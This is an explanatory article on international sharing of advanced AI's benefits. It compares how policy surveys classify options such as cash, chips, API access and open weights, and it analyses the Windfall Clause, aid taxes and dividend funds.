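# Ways to share the benefits of advanced AI between countries: how the options overlap, differ and are verified

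## What sharing the benefits of advanced AI means

International AI benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to give people in other countries a part of what advanced AI produces or makes possible. A state could send money earned from AI, pay for another country's use of an AI system, supply the chips that run such systems, or build a system jointly with other states. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), identifies calls for such efforts from groups that otherwise agree on little: the United Nations' advisory body on AI, the Chinese government, officials of the Trump administration, and OpenAI, whose charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle.

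### How an AI system is made and used

An AI system is built around a model, which is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training determines the weights. For a language model, a computer hides the next word of a text, compares the model's prediction with the real word, adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. According to Dennis and colleagues, some of the largest known training datasets contain more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), equivalent to about 128 million books.

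Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers use thousands of specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units, housed in data centres. People in the field call the processing power these chips supply "compute". The compute for two 2023 models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, cost an estimated $78 million and $191 million respectively. Developers also need data, skilled people and technical knowledge. Together with chips, these are the development resources for AI, and a large supply of one is of little use without the others.

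A trained model needs chips every time someone uses it. Those chips can be in another country, so a person with a phone can use a powerful model even where there is no data centre. Most people do so through an application such as ChatGPT. A software firm that wants to build its own product on a model usually gets API access, which lets its program send requests over the internet and receive answers. The model's owner keeps the weights and the hardware, charges by the token, and can limit or end the service. Some developers instead publish the weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines and alter it, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies.

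### From chip to profit

Suppose a developer spends one euro on a little time on a chip. Part of that euro goes up the supply chain to Nvidia, which dominates the design of advanced chips, and to the Dutch company ASML, which dominates the market for the machines that print them. The developer combines the chip time with data, engineers and training methods to make a small part of a model, then sells access to the finished model. A clinic might subscribe directly, or a second firm might pay for API access, build a tool that recognises crop diseases, and pass some of the cost on to farmers. If customers pay more than the total cost, the developer gets its euro back with a profit, which goes to shareholders and to whichever country taxes the company.

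There is something to share at each of these stages. Before training, a sender could supply chips or computing time, give access to its data, train engineers or publish its methods. Once the model exists, its owner could release the weights or lower the price of API access, or a government could subsidise that access. At the product stage, a donor could pay for applications in health or farming, or provide machines with AI built in. Finally, a company could give away some of the money it earns, or a state could tax that money and pass on the revenue. Dennis and colleagues sort these options into three groups: development resources, access to AI systems and financial proceeds. Other surveys group them differently.

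The stage at which benefits are shared affects how useful they are to the receiving country. Almost any country can use a share of the profits, but chips are useful only to one that already has engineers, data and a steady power supply. Such a country can also use the chips to make things the sender didn't plan for.

### What counts as sharing

The full definition in Dennis and colleagues is efforts to "support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits". This covers only deliberate efforts. If a shopkeeper in Accra starts using a chatbot because it is free and handy, a benefit has crossed a border, but nobody has shared it in this sense. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) make the same distinction in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, between resources that spread passively through markets and resources that somebody sets out to spread.

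The definition includes sharing done out of self-interest. Dennis and colleagues count loans from the Export-Import Bank of the United States that help poorer countries buy American AI, and regional discounts of the kind that Netflix and Microsoft already offer for profit. This makes the boundary of the definition unclear, since a discount meant to win customers looks the same from outside as one meant to help them. The definition also covers many kinds of benefit, from cash to chips. Some other surveys use "benefit sharing" more narrowly, to mean handing over what AI produces, as money or as the work of AI-run machines, and leave out AI systems and the means to build them.

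Wiaterek and Snoeij describe both "sharing" and "benefits" as "nebulous and contested", because "sharing" may refer to what is really dependence, and "benefits" leaves out where the profits came from.

### Three motives

Dennis and colleagues identify three kinds of reasons for sharing AI's benefits. The first is growth in poorer countries. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and in 2024 only 17% of the targets under the UN's Sustainable Development Goals were on course for 2030. AI could help, but by replacing cheap labour it could also remove an advantage on which many poorer economies depend. The World Bank's more recent *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, not far below the 18.7% in rich ones. It also estimates that generative AI puts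 4.5% of jobs in developing economies at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in rich countries.

The second motive is technological self-determination, a nation's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs, without undue outside control. The worry is that a few states will control systems that other countries' economies and public services rely on, and will use that control as leverage, as oil-producing states have done with oil. Benefit sharing can reduce or increase this dependence. If a receiving state plans its services around a promised benefit and the sender then withdraws it, the receiver may be worse off than if it had never received it. A sender might also attach terms, such as a ban on building rival models or a requirement to use only cloud services from the sender's companies.

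The third motive applies mainly to the states that lead in AI. They may share to win partners for their export controls, to take markets before a rival does, or to draw other countries into common safety standards by tying benefits to membership. Sharing might also make it less damaging to come second in an AI race, and so reduce the temptation to cut corners. Leading states may also share to protect themselves, since a country that gives its neighbours good tools against cyberattacks is less likely to suffer from an attack that spreads. China's Global AI Governance Initiative lists shared benefits among its fundamental principles, and the United States pledged $100 million under its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. Dennis and colleagues read both as signs that leading states see strategic value in sharing.

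The best way to share the benefits of AI depends on what the sharing is for, so people with different motives can want different things from the same budget. Suppose a rich state sets aside €50 million for a low-income country. Someone who cares about growth and poverty has good reason to choose cash, which can go straight to the poorest households to spend on a roof, school fees or a phone. Someone who cares about self-determination would rather spend the money on a national computing centre and training for engineers. The country's AI developers would gain first from that, and other citizens would benefit later, if at all. Clare, Manning and Dennis write in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a short summary with the same title as the full report, that money gives receivers the most flexibility but may do nothing for a country that wants a part in developing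 AI.

### Whether markets will do it anyway

One objection is that nobody needs to arrange for the benefits of AI to be shared, because software spreads more easily than tractors or turbines. Dennis and colleagues report that by early 2025, users in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open Llama 2 models hundreds of millions of times, the price of API access was falling fast, and the main chatbots were available in most of the world. Companies want new customers and may already be selling below cost to get them. A country also doesn't need to build its own model to gain from AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, from October 2026, largely agrees, saying that technology itself "is no longer the biggest bottleneck" because cloud services have made powerful tools cheaper and easier to get.

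Use is growing. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period, and its latest report covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The figures below for late 2025 and early 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). Those for the second quarter of 2026 come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the September report. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

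| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The divide is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio has hardly changed, because use is growing at a similar rate in both halves of the world from very different starting points. Both sides of the argument can therefore cite these figures, which are also rough. Microsoft derives them from data on its own products and adjusts for differences in devices and internet access. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns of weak coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and notes that the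 measure leaves out AI built into other software. The measure also counts a person who tried a chatbot once the same as one who works with it all day.

The main reply to the objection is that many people lack the basics for using AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet in 2026 and 2 billion do not. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries, according to ITU (2026). 5G networks reach 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income countries, where only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone. The World Bank reports that nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity and more than two-thirds have no reliable internet. Microsoft's *AI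 Diffusion Report* estimates that almost four billion people lack the electricity, connectivity or computing they need to use AI.

A lack of skills and language barriers limit AI use even where people have internet access. About 23% of formal firms in India report some use of AI, compared with 43% in the United States, and the World Bank finds a wider gap for advanced uses. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that firms that have not adopted AI mostly cite lack of knowledge and high costs. Microsoft found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages are scarce in training data, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict.

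Price is also a barrier. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, and Dennis and colleagues calculate that a year's subscription would take at least a fifth of average annual income in a low-income country. Moderate use of a leading model through its API cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly GDP per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. The point about price is probably the weakest part of the reply, because the price of a given level of ability was already falling quickly when they did the calculation. The cost of getting online is a more persistent problem. According to the ITU, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of income per head in the least developed countries, about three times the accepted target of 2%.

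All this is good evidence that markets alone will be slow and uneven, but weaker evidence for sharing AI in particular. A school without power needs power first, and a treaty on chips or model access will not provide it. Dennis and colleagues accept this point and treat basic digital infrastructure as necessary for every option, including cash, since money buys less where there is nothing to connect to. The World Bank lists power, connectivity, skills and institutions as the things to fix now, and sees a risk that AI will widen the gaps between countries unless governments deliberately address them.

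The case for agreements is stronger for benefits that markets would not spread on their own. Competition can make a chatbot cheap in Ethiopia, but it does not give Ethiopians a share of the developer's profits or ensure that the service will still be available in five years. It also does not get chips past export controls, and the United States, with Japan and the Netherlands, already restricts sales of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The open models that the objection relies on may also become scarcer. According to the World Bank, the share of notable new models released openly has fallen steadily since 2020. The objection is therefore strongest against schemes that subsidise everyday use, and much weaker against those that share income or the means to build AI.

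### What each side would have to prove

A promise to share is also easy to break. Rich countries have long had a UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, but only five of 31 OECD members exceeded it in 2023. Dennis and colleagues expect this record to make receiving states sceptical of new pledges. Sharing agreements therefore need verification, which means any process by which the parties check whether the others are complying. The receiving state wants to know whether the sender delivered what it promised, such as the full sum, the agreed hours of computing time, or the same model that other customers get. The sending state wants to know whether the receiver kept the benefit from misuse or resale, for instance whether chips meant for a university ended up in a weapons laboratory or with a third country under embargo. The difficulty of each check depends on what was shared.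 With cash, the main technical question is whether the money arrived. Chips can be counted on delivery, but the sender also needs to know where they go and how they are used afterwards.

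## How different surveys sort the options

A sharing agreement needs clear names for the benefits it covers, because each kind calls for different checks. Published surveys do not agree on those names. Suppose a rich country offers Ghana €5 million a year from a tax on AI companies, a medical model that Ghanaian hospitals can use over the internet, 500 chips for a university, and a fleet of robots that repair roads. Dennis and colleagues would call the whole package "benefit sharing", while Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, would apply the term only to the money and the robots.

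People seem to choose the definition of benefit sharing that suits their purpose rather than divide into rival camps, so it helps to know what each survey was for. Lennart Heim, who co-authored the report by Dennis and colleagues, also wrote the 2024 blog post "AI Benefit Sharing Options". Harack and colleagues cite that post in a footnote as a broader take on the concept that overlaps with their other categories. Sumaya Nur Adan, who worked on the Harack report, is also the first author of a paper that uses the term broadly.

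### Stages of production and types of promise

Dennis and colleagues wanted to bring order to a debate in which people were calling for very different things. They sort the options into development resources, access to AI systems and financial proceeds, three groups that they say roughly match the stages of production. The match is not exact because compute, for example, appears in their diagram under both resources and access, since the same chips can train a model and run it afterwards.

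Harack and colleagues wanted to know which international agreements states could verify, so they sort agreements by what one state would promise another. They group them into five families, each built on one basic action: transferring knowledge, transferring resources, pooling resources, preparing for emergencies, and regulating AI. The family for transferring resources contains three types of agreement. A state can transfer development resources, such as chips, remote use of chips, or training for professionals. It can provide access to AI systems, either by handing over a completed model or through an API. Or it can "share benefits", which covers sending cash, lending AI-run machines, and giving such machines away.

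The narrow sense therefore covers only what AI produces, such as a repaired road or a euro of tax on an AI company's profits. This is clear enough for cash and borrowed robots, but less clear for robots that Ghana keeps, because a working robot contains a model. Grouping cash with robots is also odd in a survey about verification. Harack and colleagues say that a state receiving cash may not have to prove anything, while a state receiving robots has to show that it can protect them from theft and resale. Robots belong with completed models if the options are sorted by what the recipient has to prove.

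Two other divisions between categories in the Harack scheme do follow from how sharing is verified. Research findings and training methods are separate from chips because a receiver can count chips but cannot easily tell whether the sender has held back part of what it knows. Pooling is separate because the resources go to a new institution that oversees a joint project. Dennis and colleagues have no separate category for pooling and treat a shared pool of compute, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, as one way to share development resources.

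Harack and colleagues call all their types ideal ones, kept artificially narrow so that they can examine each part separately. They do not claim that real agreements will fit neatly into these types, and they accept that pooling resources for a goal such as sustainable development "overlaps heavily" with their other types.

### Bargains, safety and instruments

A government that wants something in return for sharing has reason to count more things as benefits. One grouping of what the United States could offer has four clusters: money and resources, frontier AI (the most advanced systems), national security, and seats at the table. The security cluster ranges from help against terrorism to protection under the American nuclear umbrella. A seat at the table might be the right to add tests to those that American developers run on their models. Some of these offers do not come from AI. They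 are included because a state that gives up its own AI programme may fear for its safety, and money would do little to reduce that fear.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as distributing what AI offers fairly and opening access to it, but only "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are spreading the economic gains, transferring technology while building the capacity to use it, and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Non-proliferation, a term from nuclear policy, means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading. It fits oddly with the other two pillars because it consists largely of withholding things from other countries.

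The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) gives a similar definition, "balancing widespread access with non-proliferation", and lists proposals for the AI summit in India in February 2026. The proposals include computing credits, open models, and patent pools, through which several patent holders license their inventions together. A patent licence fits poorly into any scheme based on transfers, because it gives only permission to use an invention.

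*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts the options by the instrument governments would use and names a precedent for each. It cites the World Health Organization's assistance to its members for capacity building, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property for technology transfer, and the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, for financing. Compute, algorithms, data and applications all come under technology transfer, which keeps the scheme simple but obscures the difference between using an AI model and being able to build one.

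Its financing category is also easy to confuse with the cash in other schemes. The category covers development funds for AI, which would pay for research, infrastructure and public data. Harack and colleagues are discussing money generated by AI, in an amount that could rise and fall with the performance of certain companies. Ghana's government could spend €5 million of that money on nurses, but it would have to spend €5 million from the development funds on data centres, datasets or laboratories.

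*Voice and Access in AI* places initiatives on a spectrum instead of sorting them into categories. The spectrum runs from a country creating its own models to structured access, in which a country uses a model that somebody else runs and controls. An initiative's position is a fair measure of how much the country depends on others. Cash has no position on the spectrum because a country could spend the money at either end.

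### The older practice of listing benefits

Treaty drafters met a similar problem with genetic resources. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010, which has 142 parties, covers cases such as a drug company developing a medicine from another country's native plant. The plant's home country gives access to the genetic material and receives part of the benefits in return. A country that requires its consent for access must have "fair and non-arbitrary rules" for granting it, according to *Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing* (2015). With AI, "access" refers instead to what the poorer country hopes to receive, and that country may have nothing comparable to genetic resources to offer in return.

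The annex to the Nagoya Protocol sorts benefits into two lists, monetary and non-monetary, without a theory of what a benefit is (Convention on Biological Diversity, *The Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing*). The monetary list has ten entries, including fees per sample, milestone payments, royalties, research funding and joint ventures. The non-monetary list begins with sharing the results of research and development. Benefits "may include, but not be limited to" these entries, and the two sides of each deal agree on their own terms. The protocol also has separate articles on capacity, technology transfer and finance (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Text of the Nagoya Protocol*).

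A list like this would let states agree on items without first agreeing on a definition. But the split between monetary and non-monetary benefits is too coarse for AI, because it would put a chatbot subscription and a shipment of chips in the same category. The two categories overlap even for plants. The annex counts joint ownership of patents and other intellectual property as monetary, although a co-owner may get some control over an invention as well as income from it.

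An open list of benefits also doesn't close gaps elsewhere in the treaty. The protocol did not explicitly cover digital records of genetic sequences, which a company can use without needing the plant itself. In February 2025 the members of the wider convention launched a separate fund, the Cali Fund, to collect money from companies that use such data. An AI treaty could leave a similar gap if it tied payments to the profits of companies that sell AI, since much of the gain may go to companies that use it. Listing benefits also doesn't guarantee that countries will receive them. Wiaterek and Snoeij write that in global health, countries that supply genetic resources have usually not received the benefits of the research in return, such as pandemic-related products.

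### Twelve items in four schemes

The table below compares Dennis and colleagues' stages, Harack and colleagues' agreement types, the four clusters of American offers, and Adan and colleagues' pillars. "Not listed" means a scheme has no explicit place for the item. The last column is inferred from the pillars' broad names.

| Item | Stage of production | Type of agreement | American offer | Pillar |
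|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from AI profits | Financial proceeds | Share benefits | Money and resources | Economic gains |
| Shares in an AI company | Financial proceeds | Not listed | Money and resources, or a seat at the table if they carry votes | Economic gains |
| API access | Access to AI systems | Access to AI systems | Frontier AI | Technology transfer |
| Weights published for everyone | Access to AI systems | Not listed | Not listed | Technology transfer |
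| Chips | Development resources | Development resources | Frontier AI | Technology transfer |
| Cloud credits | Development resources | Development resources | Frontier AI | Technology transfer |
| Training for engineers | Development resources | Development resources | Money and resources, or frontier AI | Capacity-building |
| Methods for training models | Development resources | Transfer knowledge | Frontier AI | Technology transfer |
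| Robots that repair roads | Not listed | Share benefits | Money and resources | Economic gains or technology transfer |
| A shared computing centre | Development resources | Pool resources | Not listed | Technology transfer |
| Military protection | Not listed | Not listed | National security | Not listed |
| Limits on dangerous models | A safeguard on sharing | Regulate | What the receiver gives in return | Non-proliferation |

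All four schemes put cash and chips in separate categories, which is the distinction that matters most for security. They differ most on how they treat limits on dangerous models. Adan and colleagues count these limits as part of benefit sharing, while an American negotiator treats them as a condition for it.

### Five cases on the border

Definitions matter most when someone has to count contributions. For example, a treaty might oblige each rich member to provide €100 million of AI benefits a year, and one member might want to meet that obligation as cheaply as it can. For anything that member offered, the others would want to know what is being transferred, who controls it afterwards, what else the receiver can do with it, and whether the sender can take it back.

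Cloud credits resemble both access to AI and resources for developing it. The sender pays for time on chips in somebody else's data centre, whose owner keeps control and can end the service, just as with API access. But a receiver can do far more with some credits than with an API. Dennis and colleagues distinguish services that rent out nearly bare hardware, on which a skilled team can develop new kinds of AI, from services that provide ready-made tools for building applications. Credits for bare hardware are a development resource in every sense except that the sender can withdraw them. Credits that work only for running a finished model are closer to access. Both Dennis and colleagues and Harack and colleagues classify remote computing as a development resource, which is the safer choice, but a treaty would do better to name the permitted uses than to rely on the label.

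Company shares raise a different problem because one share can carry two rights. The right to dividends is clearly financial. The receiver can spend the income on anything, and it keeps the share unless the company's home state seizes it. The right to vote gives influence over the company. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* describes an American proposal for a public commission that would use voting shares in AI companies "to block decisions that hurt the American people". A foreign government with the same power could try to block the release of a model, and the company's home government would probably not regard that power as aid.

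In a company worth €1 trillion, €100 million buys 0.01% of the shares, so the votes would have little influence unless many receiving states pooled their shares. A treaty can avoid this problem by promising dividends and votes in separate clauses, or by promising only dividends.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses control of the model. The benefit may be large, since *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes such models as "rapidly closing the performance gap" with closed ones. Dennis and colleagues count publication as a way to share access. It is also a way to share development resources, since people can alter the model and build on it, as the Indian government plans to do in its IndiaAI initiative. Publication does not fit Harack and colleagues' category for completed models, because that category assumes that one state sends a model to another, which then guards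 it.

That mismatch affects the treaty. A sender cannot make published weights conditional on good behaviour, because a state that breaks its promises can still download them. It is also unclear who should get the credit. If a company publishes a model for commercial reasons and its government reports this as a €100 million contribution, receiving states could reasonably object that they would have had the model anyway.

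Surveys differ on how to classify a phone with a small AI model stored on it. Its new owner controls it and will mostly use it for calls, messages and payments. The sender can stop the updates, but the model can go on working, even without an internet connection. Dennis and colleagues put phones that can run AI applications under basic digital infrastructure, outside their three groups. In the Harack scheme, the phone is arguably an AI-enabled device, so giving it away is benefit sharing in the narrow sense. Giving it away also provides access to an AI system, because the phone contains a completed model.

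The label would affect what the receiver has to do. Harack and colleagues expect a state that receives AI-enabled devices to guarantee that no other state will get them, and they compare this to the limits on re-exporting weapons. That rule makes sense for a surveillance drone but would be absurd for a million cheap phones. The label would also affect how much of a device's cost counts towards the sender's obligation. If a €100 phone counted in full, the sender could meet its whole obligation with a million phones that people would value almost as much without the AI. Counting only the extra cost of the AI would be fairer.

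A sale at the market price transfers the same things a gift would. If a Brazilian company buys 1,000 chips, it controls them and can train models on them or resell them, and the seller cannot simply take them back. Harack and colleagues include such sales, writing of states that "share with (or sell to)" others and allowing for motives anywhere between purely commercial and purely political. This suits a study of verification, because a government that fears its chips will end up in a weapons programme has the same fear whether it sold them or gave them away.

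For the €100 million treaty, though, a sale should normally count for nothing, because otherwise a government could report its companies' ordinary exports as generosity. Dennis and colleagues require a deliberate effort to widen access, which would rule out most sales but not settle every case. Where export controls block a purchase, permission to buy at full price is worth a good deal to the buyer. The benefit is then the export licence, which costs the sending government no money, and that government can refuse the next one.

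### What a treaty has to settle

Much of the disagreement over terms disappears once a treaty specifies what will be shared. *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* uses the same three categories as Dennis and colleagues, but calls the last one "Sharing Financial Benefits" where they refer to proceeds. No state would gain or lose from the different name. It also doesn't matter whether a course for engineers counts as a resource, knowledge or capacity building, as long as the treaty sets how many people will attend and who will pay.

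The general word causes trouble when a treaty relies on it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft agreement to limit the computing power used for AI. In its article on sharing, states promise to work in good faith on measures so that "potential benefits from safe and beneficial artificial intelligence systems are distributed globally", but the article does not specify what those benefits are. A leading state could try to comply with the broad reading by offering cheaper chatbot subscriptions, while on the narrow reading it would owe money or the work of machines, but not models or chips. Under either reading, a country that joined in the hope of building its own AI industry could be disappointed after accepting a definite limit on computing.

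Including safety in the definition of benefit sharing also affects what a sending state has to justify. A state might refuse to deliver chips because it considers them too dangerous. If non-proliferation is part of benefit sharing, as it is for Adan and colleagues, the state can argue that its refusal carries out the agreement. If non-proliferation is a separate exception, the refusal is a failure to deliver that the state has to justify, perhaps to a body that can overrule it. Leading states may refuse to sign any agreement that doesn't let them withhold dangerous technology, and an exception would give them that protection. Receiving states should prefer an exception to a broad definition because it would also make leading states give reasons for refusing.

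None of these schemes sorts benefits by how easily the sender can withdraw them, though that may matter more to many receivers than the stage of production. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from the think tanks that advise the G7, describes present access to AI as "fragile and reversible" and recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses. Yet Dennis and colleagues group API access with downloadable models, and Harack and colleagues group it with completed models. A model's owner can end API access within hours, but can never be sure of getting back a copy of the weights. A treaty that promised only "access to AI systems" would therefore let the sender provide only API access, which it could later withdraw.

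## Cash and other shares of AI income

Unlike API access, money is hard for the sender to take back once it has reached the receiver's bank account. The sender can still refuse to make next year's payment, and how likely that is depends on who pays and where the money comes from. The schemes that Dennis and colleagues describe take four main forms:

- A company gives away part of its profit, directly or through an intermediary.
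- A government taxes AI companies and adds the revenue to its foreign aid.
- Governments and companies pay into a multilateral fund, which makes grants to poorer countries.
- A public body holds shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends abroad.

The companies could include chip suppliers as well as developers, and in every case the recipient can spend the money as it likes.

### The Windfall Clause

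*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a GovAI report that OpenAI helped to fund, gives the most detailed design for company payments. A company that signed the clause would bind itself to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. It would sign while such profits were still unlikely, so the promise would cost little.

O'Keefe and colleagues divide the whole corporate group's profit before income tax by gross world product, the combined output of all countries in that year. They then apply rates in brackets, as an income tax does, so that each rate affects only the profit inside its bracket. They offer the brackets below as an illustration and expect a final version to differ. The dollar amounts are based on world output of $126.3 trillion, the projection for 2026 in the April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*.

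| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in 2026 dollars | Share of that part owed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues knew of only one company above the lowest threshold, the oil producer Saudi Aramco. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, had made a profit equal to about 0.06% of world output. Nvidia has almost certainly crossed the threshold since. It reported net income of $59.7 billion and $65.3 billion for the two quarters to late October 2026, or $125 billion in six months. Those figures are after tax, while the clause counts the larger pre-tax profit, so Nvidia probably earned enough in those six months to pass the threshold for a full year.

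Nvidia would still owe very little. Its operating income, which leaves out tax, interest and gains on investments, was $77.5 billion in the latest quarter. Four such quarters would total $310 billion, or about 0.25% of world output. Nvidia would owe nothing on the first $126.3 billion and 1% of the remaining $183.7 billion, which comes to $1.8 billion. That is 0.6% of its profit, less than the figure of around 1% that O'Keefe and colleagues give for a large American company's usual charitable giving. Companies that train models may owe nothing, however high their sales, if they make no profit. In early 2025 Dennis and colleagues cited reports that some leading developers were running at a loss.

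The payments become large only in the third bracket. Suppose one company earned $2.5 trillion in a year, about 2% of world output. It would owe:

- nothing on the first $126 billion;
- 1% of the next $1,137 billion, which is $11.4 billion;
- 20% of the last $1,237 billion, which is $247.4 billion.

The total is about $259 billion, or a tenth of the company's profit. If two companies earned $1.25 trillion each, they would together owe only $22.5 billion, and twenty companies with $125 billion each would owe nothing. The amount owed therefore depends on how concentrated the profits are. This suits the clause's purpose, since O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a few firms would capture most of the wealth from AI. But it makes the clause an unreliable source of income for poorer countries, because a competitive AI industry could make huge profits and owe little or nothing.

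A signatory would also have good reason to look for ways to avoid the clause. It might book its profits in a subsidiary that never signed, so O'Keefe and colleagues would extend the clause to the whole group. It might also sell its AI business to a company outside the agreement. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the sale price would count as profit, so the shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the business was worth to the seller. That argument holds for a sale at full price, but not if the leading engineers resign and found a competitor that has not signed.

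In one variant of the design, a company could owe money according to its market value. Managers cannot easily push that value down without angering shareholders, but the company might have to pay in a year without profit. In a second variant, the company promises shares instead of money. For example, a non-profit could receive bonds that convert into shares once profits pass the threshold, which would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. A third variant limits what each investor can earn and gives away the rest, as OpenAI once promised to do.

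### What became of company promises

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing could be in a company's interest because it would win goodwill from staff, customers and governments at a low expected cost. In their example, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in which case the clause would require it to pay $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance, these payments have an expected cost today of about $650 million. For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away about $414 million that year (both figures are in 2010 dollars).

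The low expected cost also matters legally, because the directors of an American company must act in the company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been an absurd salary for a company valued at $100 million earlier that year, but the grant was probably reasonable because nobody knew at the time what the options would be worth. O'Keefe and colleagues expect courts to judge a windfall promise the same way, by its expected cost on the day of signing. Dennis and colleagues are less confident, and warn that the payments could outweigh any gain in reputation.

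The argument is weakest for the companies most likely to pay. If the chance of the windfall is 50% instead of 1%, the present cost in the same example rises to about $32 billion, which is hard to justify as spending on goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues saw this problem and called their project time-sensitive.

OpenAI's history supports their concern. In 2019 it adopted a "capped-profit" structure, under which its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to OpenAI's non-profit. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues cited reports that OpenAI planned to drop this structure to attract investors. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, giving investors ordinary shares with no limit on returns and giving the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company.

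If OpenAI does moderately well, the foundation may be better off owning a quarter of the company than it was under the old rule, which gave it the excess over a cap that investors would never reach. But the old rule would have given it far more if profits became extreme. The restructuring therefore removed the promise of that excess in the situation the Windfall Clause was meant for. Even the original cap was only loosely a form of international sharing, since the non-profit could distribute the money as it saw fit.

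A company can also change a cap in its own structure more easily than a debt to someone else. Under the Windfall Clause, the company would sign a contract with an outside distributor, which could sue for the money and would have to agree to any new terms. Dennis and colleagues found no company in the AI supply chain other than OpenAI whose structure required it to give away profits above a threshold. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns but does not oblige them to pay anyone.

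The body that distributes the money also has to exist before the money arrives. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible bodies, one of them called the Windfall Trust. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, has a project of the same name. Such a trust can work out rules for paying people around the world, but it depends on companies or governments for the money.

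### Taxes, funds and dividends

Governments do not need a company's consent to tax it, and they already have agencies that collect taxes and spend aid. Dennis and colleagues suggest that expanding the existing aid budget may be enough if AI makes a country much richer. But voters and other foreign policy goals compete for the same money. Most rich countries miss the UN aid target of 0.7% of national income, even though governments publish figures that show who falls short.

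Growth alone would not make up for this. A country with a national income of €4 trillion that gives 0.3% of it in aid gives €12 billion. If AI raises its income by a tenth and the percentage stays the same, its aid increases by €1.2 billion. Meeting the 0.7% target without any growth would add €16 billion. A receiving state should therefore care more about a binding percentage than about optimistic forecasts of AI income.

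A multilateral fund would spare each company and government from having to run its own programme. Dennis and colleagues think it might also have more legitimacy and attract more of the industry. It could give grants for the Sustainable Development Goals or for infrastructure that makes AI more useful. But if the fund depended on new contributions from its members every year, it would be vulnerable, as aid is, to donors losing interest. A large endowment at the start would let it keep paying even if they did.

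Shares are one way to build such an endowment. Dennis and colleagues describe an international version of the "AI Growth Bond" that Casey, Roy and Rockall proposed in 2024, in which a public body would buy shares along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends. The fund's value would rise with that of AI companies, and so probably with the economic disruption that AI causes, which makes it a form of insurance for countries that expect to lose work to AI. If the fund buys shares at the market price with its members' money, it is an investment. Receiving states get a gift only if others supply the money or a company donates the shares.

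Dividends can also be a small part of what a company earns. Nvidia earned $2.70 per share in its latest quarter and will pay a dividend of $0.25 per share on 23 December. A fund with a million shares would receive $250,000 of its $2.7 million portion of the earnings. The company keeps the rest or buys back shares, which may raise the share price but gives the fund no cash unless it sells. A treaty that promises only dividends therefore lets the company's board decide the annual payment. States that want a steady income could let the fund sell a fixed percentage of its shares each year.

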